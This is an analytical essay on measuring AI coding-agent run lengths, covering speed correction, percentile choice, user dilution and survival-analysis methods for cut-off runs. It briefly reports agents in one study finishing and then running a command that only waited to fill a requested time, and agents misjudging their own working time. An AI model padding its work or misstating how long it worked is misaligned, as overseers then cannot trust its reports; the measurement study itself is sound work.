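The model makes no decisions while a test suite is running. The wait depends on the test suite and the computer, so a faster machine shortens it without reducing the agent's work. With continuous integration, the wait may include time in a queue for shared machines, so it can also depend on how busy other teams are.

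Time spent waiting for a test therefore counts toward how long the job took, but not toward how long the agent spent making decisions. In the 60-minute example, the job required a half-hour of tests, and the agent made its decisions before and after them.

Generation time doesn't measure decision-making either. It includes the time to first token, which Zhu and colleagues put at roughly a quarter of generation time in Codex. SyFI TraceLab also notes that its generation times are estimates from the logs and include some delay in recording events. The rest of generation time depends mostly on how much text the model writes, which is a poor guide to how much it decides. An agent may spend a minute writing routine code that follows from an earlier choice and two seconds writing a command that deletes a database.

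## Comparing runs made at different speeds

Two agents can write the same text and run the same commands yet take very different amounts of time. Splitting a turn into generation, tools and waiting shows where the time went, but the length of each part still depends on how fast the model, the computer and the people were. Before comparing run lengths across models, products or months, an analyst needs some idea of how much of the difference comes from speed.

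### Why token speed varies

The TraceLab logs show how fast models generate text in everyday work. For each step, Zhu and colleagues divided the number of output tokens by the time from the last input to the last piece of output. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. Speed varied widely from step to step, with a standard deviation of more than half the mean for both.

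These figures include the time to first token, so they understate how fast the models write once they start. Codex logs contain enough detail to estimate the initial delay and the writing speed separately. The first token takes about 3.1 seconds to arrive, and the model then writes at a median of 61.3 tokens a second. The median Codex step has only 184 output tokens, which take three seconds to write, so the delay is about half of the step. With the same delay and writing speed, a 900-token step would average about 50 tokens a second. Shorter steps therefore make a model look slower, even on identical hardware. Claude's median step is longer, at 252 tokens, which may explain part of its lead.

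Speed also falls as the context grows, because the model has more text to process at every step. Codex's median drops from about 43 tokens a second with 12,000 to 23,000 tokens of input to about 29 near 185,000, so the same output takes roughly 50% longer. Claude generates 50 to 54 tokens a second over most of its range and slows to about 43 only at around 740,000 tokens of input. Speed still varies a lot between steps with similar context lengths, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model version, the provider's scheduling and the state of its servers also affect it.

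Customers can pay for speed too. Anthropic offers one of its models in a mode that is 2.5 times faster. If a company moved all its developers to that mode, its agents' runs would get shorter, and someone looking only at the durations might conclude that developers had started giving the agents smaller jobs.

Lower reasoning effort and parallel work can also shorten a run, and both are easy to mistake for speed. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning a model does. Reasoning accounts for about 41% of Codex's output tokens in TraceLab, so a lower setting could shorten generation considerably, but the model would also be doing less work. Parallel work shortens the wall-clock duration but not the summed time of all the agents, so it helps to report both times.

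### Five times as long for a similar score

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied how long agents take and how well they control that time. One early experiment used ProgramBench, where an agent without internet access receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 85 minutes on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex took 17.5. Their mean test-pass rates were much closer, at 65.1% and 60.5%.

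This gap probably arose mostly because Opus wrote several times as much text. Slow tools can't explain much of it, because over 80% of the time was spent on generation. Token speed doesn't explain it either, since the two models typically ran at 62 and 81 tokens a second, a difference of about 30%.

The researchers at first attributed the gap to the harness and the level of effort. In their paper, they say more cautiously that the gap does not show the effect of the harness alone, since the models' behaviour, the providers' response times and the way each model connects to its harness also differed. Their caution seems right, because the experiment changed the model and the harness together. Each agent also had to start by estimating how long it would take, which could have influenced how long it worked.

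A longer run isn't always wasteful. In tests of newer models on ProgramBench, Opus 5 took a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about half an hour and scored 82.0%. The extra hour may well have been worthwhile.

In a later experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko separated the effects of model and harness by running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Codex and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code, on 18 exam questions and 16 agentic tasks. Fable's runs took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code. On the exam questions, its runs were longer because it wrote 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex, at the same speed of about 80 tokens a second. The extra tokens did not improve its answers, as it got 43 of 54 right in Codex and 48 in Claude Code.

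Astra's runs were only about 7% longer in Claude Code than in Codex, so the size of a harness effect depends on the model, and no single correction factor will convert Claude Code minutes into Codex minutes. Both swapped setups sent their requests through OpenRouter, an intermediary between users and model providers, which may have contributed to the differences.

### When the prompt sets the length

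Sometimes a run is long because the user asked for a long run. In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including coding, computer use and research. They added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for the whole of a set period, from one minute to 60 hours, and tried three periods per task. A timer outside the agent's container measured how long each run lasted.

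Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times as long, Sol five times as long and Fable less than twice as long. With no time request, the median run was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

With the additional time, the score rose for only about a quarter of tasks. For nearly two-thirds, it was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest. The researchers also read transcripts to see how the agents had used the time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which could have been useful.

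An eight-hour run means something different if the prompt asked for eight hours, so anyone who reports the duration should mention that request. Adjusting such a run for speed makes little sense, because a faster model would probably fill the same eight hours with more text, checking or waiting.

### Faster models under a time limit

A time limit raises the opposite problem, because it caps the duration while the amount of work varies. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent had to find a suitable specialist model and write the code to run it. Wiedmann and colleagues reason that an agent built on a faster model gets more done within the same limit.

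That is plausible, but their measurements suggest that the advantage can be small. The smallest of their three Qwen models generated tokens about 80% faster than the largest (127 a second against 70) but completed only 18% more steps per minute (7.2 against 6.1). It used its speed partly to take more, shorter steps, so even the 18% lead overstates how much further it got.

Tool time also limited how much a faster model could shorten a run. Across the five models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, tools took 54–73% of the run time. If tools take 60% of a run, doubling the model's speed shortens the run by only 20%, and even an infinitely fast model would shorten it by only 40%. Claude Sonnet 5 spent the largest share of its time on tools and completed only 3.6 steps a minute, although it generated text faster than the largest Qwen model.

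Token speed also varied much less in this experiment than in TraceLab, with a standard deviation of 16–26% of the mean for each model. Everyday logs mix many models and context lengths and cover months of changing provider load, so correcting for speed matters more for them than for a benchmark that a team runs on its own servers.

### Comparing within one environment

Another approach is to limit which runs are compared. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei, Beihang University and Fudan University, tests coding agents on 153 tasks of adding features to apps or fixing bugs in them. It treats wall-clock time as comparable only within one execution environment. The measured time includes builds and other work on the local computer, so it varies with the hardware, the load on the build server, and the state of the file system and the simulated phone.

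The benchmark's clock runs from when the agent process starts until it finishes. The measured time includes builds that the agent launches but not the checks that the researchers run afterwards. All eight models used the same agent software and completed the full set of tasks three times.

Average times still differed widely. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview averaged 394 seconds per task and completed 56.0% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 took almost five times as long, at 1,936 seconds, and completed 58.4%. The two models' completion rates overlapped across the three runs. GLM-5.2 also processed 2.6 times as many tokens, so slow serving is unlikely to explain the whole difference in time.

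Using one environment makes tool times comparable, but providers may still serve their models at different speeds. *OpenHarmony Bench* also warns that an agent that fails early can look faster because it does less work. This applies to any comparison of run lengths, so durations are best reported with success rates.

### Asking the agent how long it worked

Adjusting for speed requires recorded times, and an agent's own statement can't replace them. On 23 tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each of three agents how long its finished run had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time. Without that tool, but with its usual tools and the full session, Sol was still only about 7% off on a typical run.

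The researchers then removed timestamps and other clues about time from the transcripts. Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Much of the error came from short exam questions. Without those, the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Even an error factor of 1.4 could turn an hour into an estimate of 84 or 43 minutes.

A language model has no internal clock, so an agent asked how long a run took has to infer the time from its context, such as the dates on files or the running time in a test report. An analyst can read those timestamps directly and more reliably if they are available, and without them the agent's answer is a guess.

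A simple count of the events in a transcript can track running time as well as the agent's own report does. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with the true running time in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, while the agents' reports had correlations of 0.86 and 0.48. An agent's claim to have worked for three hours therefore still needs checking against the log.

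### Recomputing a run at a reference speed

With a good log, an analyst can estimate how long a run would have taken under standard conditions. Generation is the easiest part. The accounting identity for a turn already separates the number of tokens from the speed, so the analyst can keep the recorded tokens and substitute a reference speed:

reference generation time = N × f + O / s

Here N is the number of steps, O is the total number of output tokens, and f and s now stand for the reference time to first token and the reference speed. The result excludes the provider's queue and the effects of server load and paid fast modes. It also excludes the slowdown at long contexts, unless the analyst chooses values of f and s that change with context length.

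To compare tool time across machines, the analyst should convert it to time on one reference machine. The best method is to restore the project to its state before each slow command and rerun the command on the reference machine. A few long calls usually account for most of the tool time, so rerunning those is often enough. If reruns aren't possible, the analyst can time some typical builds and tests on both machines and scale the original times by the ratio. Scaling won't work for web requests or fixed delays, which a faster processor doesn't shorten. If tools ran in parallel, the analyst should also recalculate the overlap, because a different call may finish last on the reference machine.

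Waits for people should stay as recorded, on a separate line. A faster model doesn't make a developer come back from lunch sooner.

The hour-long bug-fixing run shows how much this can change. Suppose the reference conditions make all generation 2.5 times faster and cut each of the three test runs from ten minutes to one.

| Part of the run | As recorded (minutes) | Reference conditions (minutes) |
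|---|---|---|
| Generation | 20 | 8 |
| Test runs | 30 | 3 |
| Short tool calls | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for approval | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 21 |

The run is now about a third as long, although the agent did the same work. Excluding the approval, its duration falls from 52 minutes to 13. The developer's eight minutes are unchanged but now make up 38% of the total, up from 13%.

If "2.5 times faster" applies only to writing and the time to first token is unchanged, generation takes 10.4 minutes and the whole run takes 23.4 minutes.

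Both totals belong in a report. The recorded hour is how long the job took, as the user experienced it. The 21 minutes is an estimate that allows a fairer comparison with runs on other systems, provided the report also gives the reference speed and describes the machine.

The choice of reference speed can change which run is longer. Suppose run A has 24 minutes of generation and 6 of tool use, while run B has 8 of generation and 18 of tool use. A is longer, at 30 minutes to B's 26. If generation were 2.5 times faster, A would take 15.6 minutes and B would take 21.2. Neither order is more correct, so if two plausible reference speeds give different orders, the analyst should report that neither run is clearly longer.

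### Differences that remain after the correction

A reference speed cannot correct for a model that needs fewer steps. Suppose a second model fixes the same bug in 60 steps instead of 120, with the same number of tokens per step and everything else unchanged. Under the reference conditions, its generation time is 4 minutes and its total time is 17 minutes, compared with a total of 21 for the first model. Anyone who treats run length as a measure of autonomy would rank the second model lower, even though it was more efficient.

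Wiedmann and colleagues found a similar contrast on three of their tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 13.5 steps and 244 seconds, while the largest Qwen model averaged 24.7 steps and 342 seconds. Sonnet generated text about 20% faster, but the difference in steps was much larger. Sonnet's average score was slightly lower, so its shorter runs did not mean better results.

Tokens are an imperfect common unit because models divide text into them differently. The same paragraph may count as 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another, so a single reference speed in tokens per second would make the second model look slower at writing it. This rarely matters within one model family, but it adds an error to comparisons between different companies' models that can't be detected from the log.

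The correction also assumes that the agent would have taken the same steps at a different speed, which may not be true. A test that would pass on a fast machine and end the run might hit a time limit on a slow one, leading the agent to look for a fault that doesn't exist. An agent that polls a long command would make fewer model calls if the command finished sooner. Recomputing the old log keeps the unnecessary calls, so where such effects are large, the only good solution is to rerun the whole task several times under the reference conditions.

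## Choosing between the median and the longest runs

Correcting for speed makes two runs comparable, but a product like Claude Code produces millions of turns. Describing their length with one number requires choosing a percentile, the length that a given share of turns does not exceed. Half of all turns are longer than the median, or 50th percentile, and one in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile is about sixty times the median, and in late 2025 it nearly doubled while the median hardly changed.

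### A flat median and a rising tail

In a study of agent autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions from when the agent started working until it stopped. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and the median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

The 99.9th percentile, unlike the median, rose from a seven-day average of under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, and Anthropic gives a figure of about 42 minutes elsewhere in the study.

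Anthropic offers two possible reasons for the decline. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so the turns came from a more varied group. Users had also returned from the holidays and may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks.

The researchers could measure only the net effect of product improvements and these changes in users and tasks. The data also come from one company's coding tool over a few months.

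### Jellyfish's longer tail

Jellyfish's data from the spring of 2026 have a similar shape but a longer tail. The median is 1 minute, the 95th percentile is 8 minutes, the 99th is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94 minutes (jellyfishresearch).

The newsletter calls these session durations in one place and turn durations in another, but they are almost certainly turn durations. Its chart of turn durations by model has 99.9th percentiles of roughly 70 to 100 minutes for most of the period, which is consistent with the 94-minute figure. Sessions also include the time between a user's messages, so the longest would last far more than 94 minutes.

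Press coverage of Anthropic's study also mixes up the units. The 45-second median and the rising tail both refer to turns, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the median as the time per "work step" and describes the tail as "autonomous work sessions".

Anthropic's 42 minutes and Jellyfish's 94 aren't directly comparable, so the difference between them shouldn't be read as growth. Jellyfish counts idle gaps within a turn, and its data come from its own corporate customers. Anthropic's figures cover only interactive use, while Jellyfish says its data don't directly label how a run was started and it hasn't tried to infer this. Jellyfish's longest runs could therefore include some that were scheduled or scripted.

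jellyfishresearch also splits the 99.9th percentile by model. Opus 4.6 stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes. Opus 4.7 started lower in mid-March, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. The newsletter concludes that new models are increasing how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the range for the older model. The spike is the only evidence of an increase, and it did not last.

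### What each statistic answers

The median describes the usual turn, so it is useful to a developer who wants to know how long the next request will probably take, or a product team that wants to know whether everyday use feels slow. It is almost no help in measuring long unsupervised runs, because most requests are small. In a Hacker News thread about the Anthropic study, the commenter bpodgursky describes giving an agent some tasks of 30 to 45 minutes but mostly quick questions and tiny bug fixes. If the long tasks doubled in length, that user's median would stay the same.

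The 99.9th percentile describes exceptionally long turns. Anthropic argues that the longest turns are the most informative about the most ambitious uses of Claude Code. Some surely are ambitious, but others can be long because the agent is stuck or waiting for a slow service. In 17% of interruptions, people stopped Claude Code because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. If no one is there to interrupt, such a turn could easily be among the longest.

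Data from jellyfishresearch give only limited support to the idea that long turns contain more ambitious work. New features made up 22–25% of the code changes in every group of turns, from the shortest 90% to the longest 0.1%, and bug fixes made up 25–27%. But the longest turns produced about twenty times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns below the 90th percentile, with 0.404 per turn compared with 0.020.

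However, the longest turns produced fewer commits per minute than turns below the 90th percentile, assuming that the turns Jellyfish could link to code changes were about as long as the others. Given a median of one minute and a 95th percentile of eight, those shorter turns can't average more than about four minutes, while the longest last at least 94 minutes, or about 23 times as long.

Jellyfish also finds that in 83% of the longest turns, people were actively involved for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Some of that difference comes from turn length alone, since five minutes of a person's attention is about 5% of a 94-minute turn but more than 60% of an eight-minute one.

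A third option is to weight turns by their length and report where the running time accumulates. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 turns:

| Length of each turn | Number of turns | Total minutes | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 900 | 450 | 36% |
| 5 minutes | 90 | 450 | 36% |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 270 | 21% |
| 90 minutes | 1 | 90 | 7% |

The median turn lasts 30 seconds, but turns of five minutes or more account for almost two-thirds of the 21 hours. The ten longest turns account for 29%. For someone planning computer capacity, the share of hours in long turns is more useful than the median, because a 90-minute turn can occupy a machine for as long as 180 half-minute turns.

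Everyday use is even more uneven than this example. TraceLab's median turn is 38 seconds and its mean is 4.3 minutes (258 seconds). The shorter half of the turns can't average more than 38 seconds, so they contribute at most 19 seconds to the mean. The longer half therefore accounts for at least 92% of the running time, so Claude Code and Codex run mostly on longer jobs even though most turns are quick exchanges.

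How the clock is defined also affects the median and the longest runs differently. SyFI Trace Atlas starts a turn at the user's message, while Anthropic starts it when the agent begins working. A three-second gap between the two would be a noticeable part of a 45-second median but negligible in a 45-minute turn. For the longest runs, it matters much more whether the clock keeps counting during a long wait for approval.

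### How few turns set the 99.9th percentile

Estimating the 99.9th percentile reliably takes a lot of data. In a sample of 10,000 turns, only ten lie above it, and the number of very long turns varies by chance. If exactly 0.1% of all an agent's turns last more than 94 minutes, a sample of 10,000 would typically contain between four and sixteen turns that long.

A 95% confidence interval for the 99.9th percentile runs from roughly the 17th-longest turn in the sample to the fourth-longest. In Jellyfish's data, turn length increases about 3.5-fold from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile, as turns become ten times rarer. If the same pattern holds among even longer turns, the interval around 94 minutes is about 70 to 155 minutes. Two days with identical users and tasks could therefore produce very different values.

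Sampling error might explain some of the Opus 4.7 spike. jellyfishresearch does not report how many turns each daily value is based on, and a new model usually has few users at first. Smoothing the daily values would reduce the noise, but the early ones may still be based on only a few turns. Early adopters may also have tested the model on unusually large jobs, so the spike may be weak evidence about ordinary use.

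The same problem is much less serious for Anthropic, which analysed millions of interactions. With a million turns, about 1,000 lie above the 99.9th percentile, so under the same assumption a 45-minute estimate would be accurate to within about two minutes. The near-doubling is far too large to be sampling noise.

These calculations assume that the turns are independent, but one developer who starts a slow job every evening could supply several of the ten longest turns. An analyst can allow for this by repeatedly sampling users at random, keeping all of each sampled user's turns, and recalculating the percentile each time. The spread of the results shows how much the percentile depends on which users are in the data. With fewer than about 10,000 turns, it is better to report the 95th or 99th percentile and mention the longest runs individually.

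### How newcomers can lower the percentile

A percentile can also change when new users join, even if existing users behave as before. Suppose an agent's established users complete a million turns in a month, and 0.1% of these last more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. The next month, these users do the same work, but newcomers add another million turns, of which only 0.02% last more than 45 minutes. Now only 0.06% of all turns last that long, so the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes.

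| Group | Turns | Turns over 45 minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established users | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Newcomers | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| Everyone | 2,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.06% |

Only 0.06% of all turns now last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile must be below 45 minutes. If the longest turns are distributed as they are in Jellyfish's data, it falls to about 34 minutes. Established users still have as many turns over 45 minutes as before, and newcomers have added 200 more.

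This mechanism could easily explain the decline Anthropic saw after mid-January, from over 45 minutes to about 42. Its user base doubled during those weeks, which could have caused a much larger fall. But new users probably send fewer messages each than established ones, so they may have accounted for much less than half of the turns.

Dilution by new users may also have hidden some of the earlier increase. Claude Code was gaining users throughout the autumn, and if they mostly gave it small jobs, the longest turns of established users would have grown by more than the overall figure suggests. Anthropic explains the stable lower percentiles similarly, since newcomers have less experience and tend to give the agent less freedom. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that most requests stayed small. It would be quite a coincidence if newcomers cancelled out the growth at nearly every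 percentile below the 99th.

Reporting the share of turns above a fixed length avoids some of this confusion, because shares can be combined across groups:

overall share = Σ (a group's share of all turns × its share of long turns)

In the example, the overall share is 0.5 × 0.10% + 0.5 × 0.02% = 0.06%. Percentiles can't be averaged this way, because the 99.9th percentiles of two groups don't determine the 99.9th percentile of all turns combined, even if the analyst knows how many turns each group contributed.

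Counting turns above a fixed threshold also shows how small the autumn change was as a share of use. Under the same assumption about the tail, about three turns in 10,000 last more than 45 minutes when the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes, and ten do when it is 45 minutes. Seven more turns of that length in every 10,000 would have been enough to produce nearly the whole increase.

### What smooth growth can show

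Anthropic also draws a conclusion from the shape of the increase. Its argument has four steps:

1. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly from October to January, with no jumps when new models came out.
2. If better models were the only cause, it would have jumped at each release.
3. Other factors therefore contributed, such as growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.
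4. Existing models can therefore handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang".

The increase seems to have been smooth until January. A seven-day average would spread a sudden jump over only a week, so a large one should still be visible in a three-month chart. The later trend is less clear. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a dip as the user base doubled, then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6. If better models caused that rebound, it is the kind of jump Anthropic says was missing. However, Anthropic released the model in February and published the study on the 18th, so the rebound could have lasted only a couple of weeks by then.

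The claim that better models would cause sudden jumps is harder to defend, because people don't all switch to a new model at release, and even those who switch immediately need time to learn what it can do. jellyfishresearch gives this explanation for the gradual change it saw with Opus 4.7. If a tenth of users switched each week, even a large improvement could produce a smooth ten-week rise in the overall percentile.

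Whether that counts against Anthropic depends partly on what "capability" means. Anthropic treats trust as a separate factor, but a developer who gives a new model longer jobs after three weeks of good results trusts it more because the model is better. Smooth growth makes it unlikely that new models lengthened turns immediately and automatically, and Anthropic's claim that capability wasn't the only cause is reasonable. But we can't tell from smooth growth how much of the increase would have happened without better models.

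Changes in who uses the product, and for what, could also produce a smooth trend. Anthropic finds that new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. In its June 2026 study of expertise, Anthropic also finds that a novice's prompt typically leads to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. Some of that gap reflects different tasks, but each step up the study's five-point expertise scale is still associated with 9% more actions after controlling for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family.

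The mix of work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. These changes fit with more ambitious use, but deployments and data pipelines also tend to involve slow commands, which could lengthen turns without giving the agent more decisions to make.

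The holidays also complicate Anthropic's findings. If the longest turns became shorter after mid-January because people went from hobby projects back to ordinary work, then hobby projects may have lengthened those turns in December, and part of the rise would have been seasonal. The holidays can't explain all of the rise, because it began in late September.

A slower product is unlikely to explain the longer turns on its own. A slowdown that stretched a 25-minute turn to 45 minutes would make everything take 1.8 times as long, raising a 45-second median to about 80 seconds, but the median never went above 55 seconds. Speed may still have contributed a little, because slower generation at long contexts would affect the longest turns more than the typical one.

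More waiting is harder to rule out as a cause, because typical turns spend almost no time on tools, so longer builds or test queues could raise the 99.9th percentile without affecting the median. Anthropic's definition also leaves it unclear whether a turn includes the wait at a permission prompt. If it does, the spread of automatic approval would have shortened some turns, and the increase in active work would be larger than the measured increase in duration. A monthly breakdown of the longest turns into generation, tools and waiting would largely show how much of the increase is waiting.

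Inferring a deployment overhang from longer turns needs more evidence. One useful test would be whether turns kept getting longer while people used the same model. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length for Opus 4.6 held steady for two months, with no sign that users were gradually discovering unused ability. Jellyfish's data covers different users and months from Anthropic's, so it neither contradicts nor supports Anthropic's result.

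Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence than duration because it includes whether the work succeeded. However, Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and the outcomes, and the models improved during the same period. People may have given the agent more freedom because newer models could use it well, in which case there was never much unused ability.

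An independent study of usage before and after a model release could test the argument more directly. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), METR designed one using about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, a period that included a release. The conversations come only from consumer accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so the sample may miss much of the long-running work that companies do.

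### Following the same users

In the Hacker News thread about the Anthropic study, the commenter louiereederson argues that the 99.9th percentile may only show how extreme users behave. They find the result more suspect because the lower percentiles show no clear trend, and they suggest tracking percentiles by cohort (users who joined at about the same time).

The suggestion is useful because, in the dilution example, separate figures for established users and newcomers would show that neither group had changed. Anthropic could probably produce these figures, since it already breaks down automatic approvals and interruptions by how long people have used the product.

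A cohort's longest turns may grow even if nobody's habits change, because casual users often stop using a product after a few weeks and the people left are increasingly the heavy users. An analyst can avoid this by following only people who were active every month, but the result then describes only committed users. Splitting the data into cohorts also leaves fewer long turns in each group. If ten equal cohorts share a million turns, each has only about 100 above its 99.9th percentile, and the sampling error is roughly three times as large as for the whole dataset.

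Another commenter, dmbche, calls the choice of the longest 0.1% cherry-picking, but Anthropic also gives the median and says that most other percentiles were stable. The commenter dcre defends the 99.9th percentile as a way to capture the combined effect of the model, the harness, the user's experience and trust, and the choice of task. But a change in any of these can move the number, and readers can't tell from the number alone which one changed.

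The longest runs are still well worth tracking, because an agent that works for an hour may build on an early mistake dozens of times before anyone looks, whereas one that works for 45 seconds usually returns control before much can go wrong. Even if only one turn in a thousand is that long, a product that handles a million turns a day has a thousand of them daily. Anyone deciding how to supervise agents needs to know about these runs, even if the median never changes. For that decision, the number of turns longer than an hour is more useful than the percentile, because the number still rises when more people start leaving agents to work alone, even if newcomers' short turns pull the percentile down.

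## Handling runs that were cut off, still going or left out

A count of turns longer than an hour is only reliable if the data contain those turns from start to finish. Some will still be running when the analyst exports the logs, and a user, a crash or a time limit will have stopped others early. These runs are called censored because nobody observed their natural end, and the analyst knows only their minimum length. Other runs never enter the data.

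### Why completed runs look too short

The simplest treatment is to drop every unfinished run, but this removes long runs much more often than short ones. Suppose an analyst exports the logs at noon and keeps only the runs that started after 11:00 and have finished. A five-minute run has a 92% chance of being kept, because it only has to start before 11:55. A 50-minute run has to start before 11:10, so its chance is 17%. If agents started equal numbers of each, 85% of the runs kept would be short, and the mean length would be about 12 minutes instead of 27.5.

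The bias is small when the logs cover a much longer period than any run. Over a month, about one 45-minute turn in a thousand would be unfinished at the end, so the cut-off hardly affects percentiles like Anthropic's. But about a tenth of three-day runs would be unfinished in the same month. In a trial that lasts a single afternoon, even hour-long runs may be unfinished when it ends.

### Estimating the median with censored runs

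Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how long patients survive, because some patients are still alive when the study ends and others drop out. A common remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. As *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* explains, "survival" in these methods can mean the time until any event of interest, so the event here can be the end of a run. A censored run counts for as long as someone observed it and then leaves the calculation, without counting as an ending. *Enhancing Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Survival Prediction through Multi-Omics Integration*, which uses the estimator on patients, gives the formula:

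S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of runs that last longer than t. The product has one factor for each time tᵢ, up to t, at which at least one run ended. In each factor, dᵢ is the number of runs that ended at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still under observation just before tᵢ.

Take eight runs, with lengths in minutes and a plus sign after each censored one: 2, 4, 6+, 10, 15+, 30, 45+, 60+.

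| Minute at which a run ended | Runs under observation | Share that continued | Estimated share still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 10 | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

The run censored at 6 minutes (6+) is counted among those still going at minutes 2 and 4 and then drops out, so only five runs remain at minute 10. The estimated median is 30 minutes, the first time at which the share still running is half or less. The median of the four completed runs is only 7 minutes. Treating the censored runs as if they had ended when last seen gives a median of 12.5 minutes, which is still too low if they would have gone on for much longer.

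Thirty minutes is a rough estimate because only three runs were left by then, so a single ending lowered the curve from 60% to 40%. *Online tutorial on survival analysis for biomarker discovery* warns that people easily read too much into these curves as the number of subjects shrinks. The curve stops at 40% because neither of the last two runs had ended, so the data can't give even a 75th percentile. Anyone who estimates a high percentile this way should say how many runs were still under observation at that point.

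Kaplan–Meier also works for computer programs. *Too much information* studied solvers, which search for a solution to a logical formula. In some experiments, finishing every formula would have taken too long, so the researchers stopped some runs early and used Kaplan–Meier to estimate the distribution of running times.

### When an interruption counts as an ending

An interrupted run is censored if the analyst wants to know how long the agent would have continued. If the analyst instead wants to know how long people let agents work, the interruption ends the run, and its length is fully known. Anthropic's turn durations measure how long people let agents work, because timing stops when a turn is interrupted.

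Kaplan–Meier also assumes that a censored run's remaining length would have been typical of runs that had already lasted as long. This is reasonable for an export at noon, which cuts off runs regardless of how they are going. It is also reasonable for a fixed time limit, although the data then can't show what would have happened beyond the limit. Interruptions often break the assumption, because a person who interrupts an agent usually has a reason connected with the run.

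Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 17% of them, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Many of those turns would probably have lasted longer than average, so treating them as ordinary censored runs makes the estimate too low. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. The agent may have had little left to do, which would make the estimate too high. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and it is hard to guess how long a misdirected agent would have kept going.

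The effect can be large. In the eight-run example, suppose a user interrupted the runs marked 6+ and 15+, while the other two censored runs were still going at the export. Kaplan–Meier estimates that 40% of runs would last longer than half an hour without interruptions. The true share among these eight is 50% if both interrupted agents were hanging and would have run for hours, but 25% if both were a minute from finishing. The recorded lengths are the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which share is right.

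### Reporting each type of ending

An analyst can avoid the assumption about interruptions by reporting cumulative incidence, which is the share of runs that have ended in a particular way by a given time. For endings of type k:

share ended by time t = Σ S(before tᵢ) × dₖᵢ / nᵢ

Here dₖᵢ is the number of runs that ended in that way at time tᵢ. Every type of ending now counts as an ending in S, so only runs with no observed ending at all, such as those still going at the export, remain censored. In the eight-run example, the shares after 30 minutes are:

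| State after 30 minutes | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Finished by the agent | 50% |
| Interrupted by the user | 25% |
| Still running | 25% |

A Kaplan–Meier estimate that censors interruptions would put the finished share at 60%. That is the share expected to finish if nobody interrupted, whereas 50% actually finished. Censoring interruptions instead of counting them as endings also raises the median run length from 10 minutes to 30.

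Such a table should list questions from the agent separately. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some of these stops have little to do with how long an agent can work. Anthropic found that 12% of Claude's reasons for stopping were requests for missing credentials or access, which the user could have provided before the run began. Crashes and spending limits also need their own categories, because an analyst who labels every case "stopped" can't tell whether runs got longer because the agent improved or because someone raised the limit.

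### Runs caught in progress

Sampling runs that are currently active has the opposite bias to dropping unfinished ones. Suppose agents start equal numbers of 1-minute and 59-minute runs. The mean length is 30 minutes. At any given moment, however, about 59 of every 60 active runs are long ones, because each long run stays active 59 times as long. The average full length of a run caught in progress is the mean of the squared lengths divided by the mean length:

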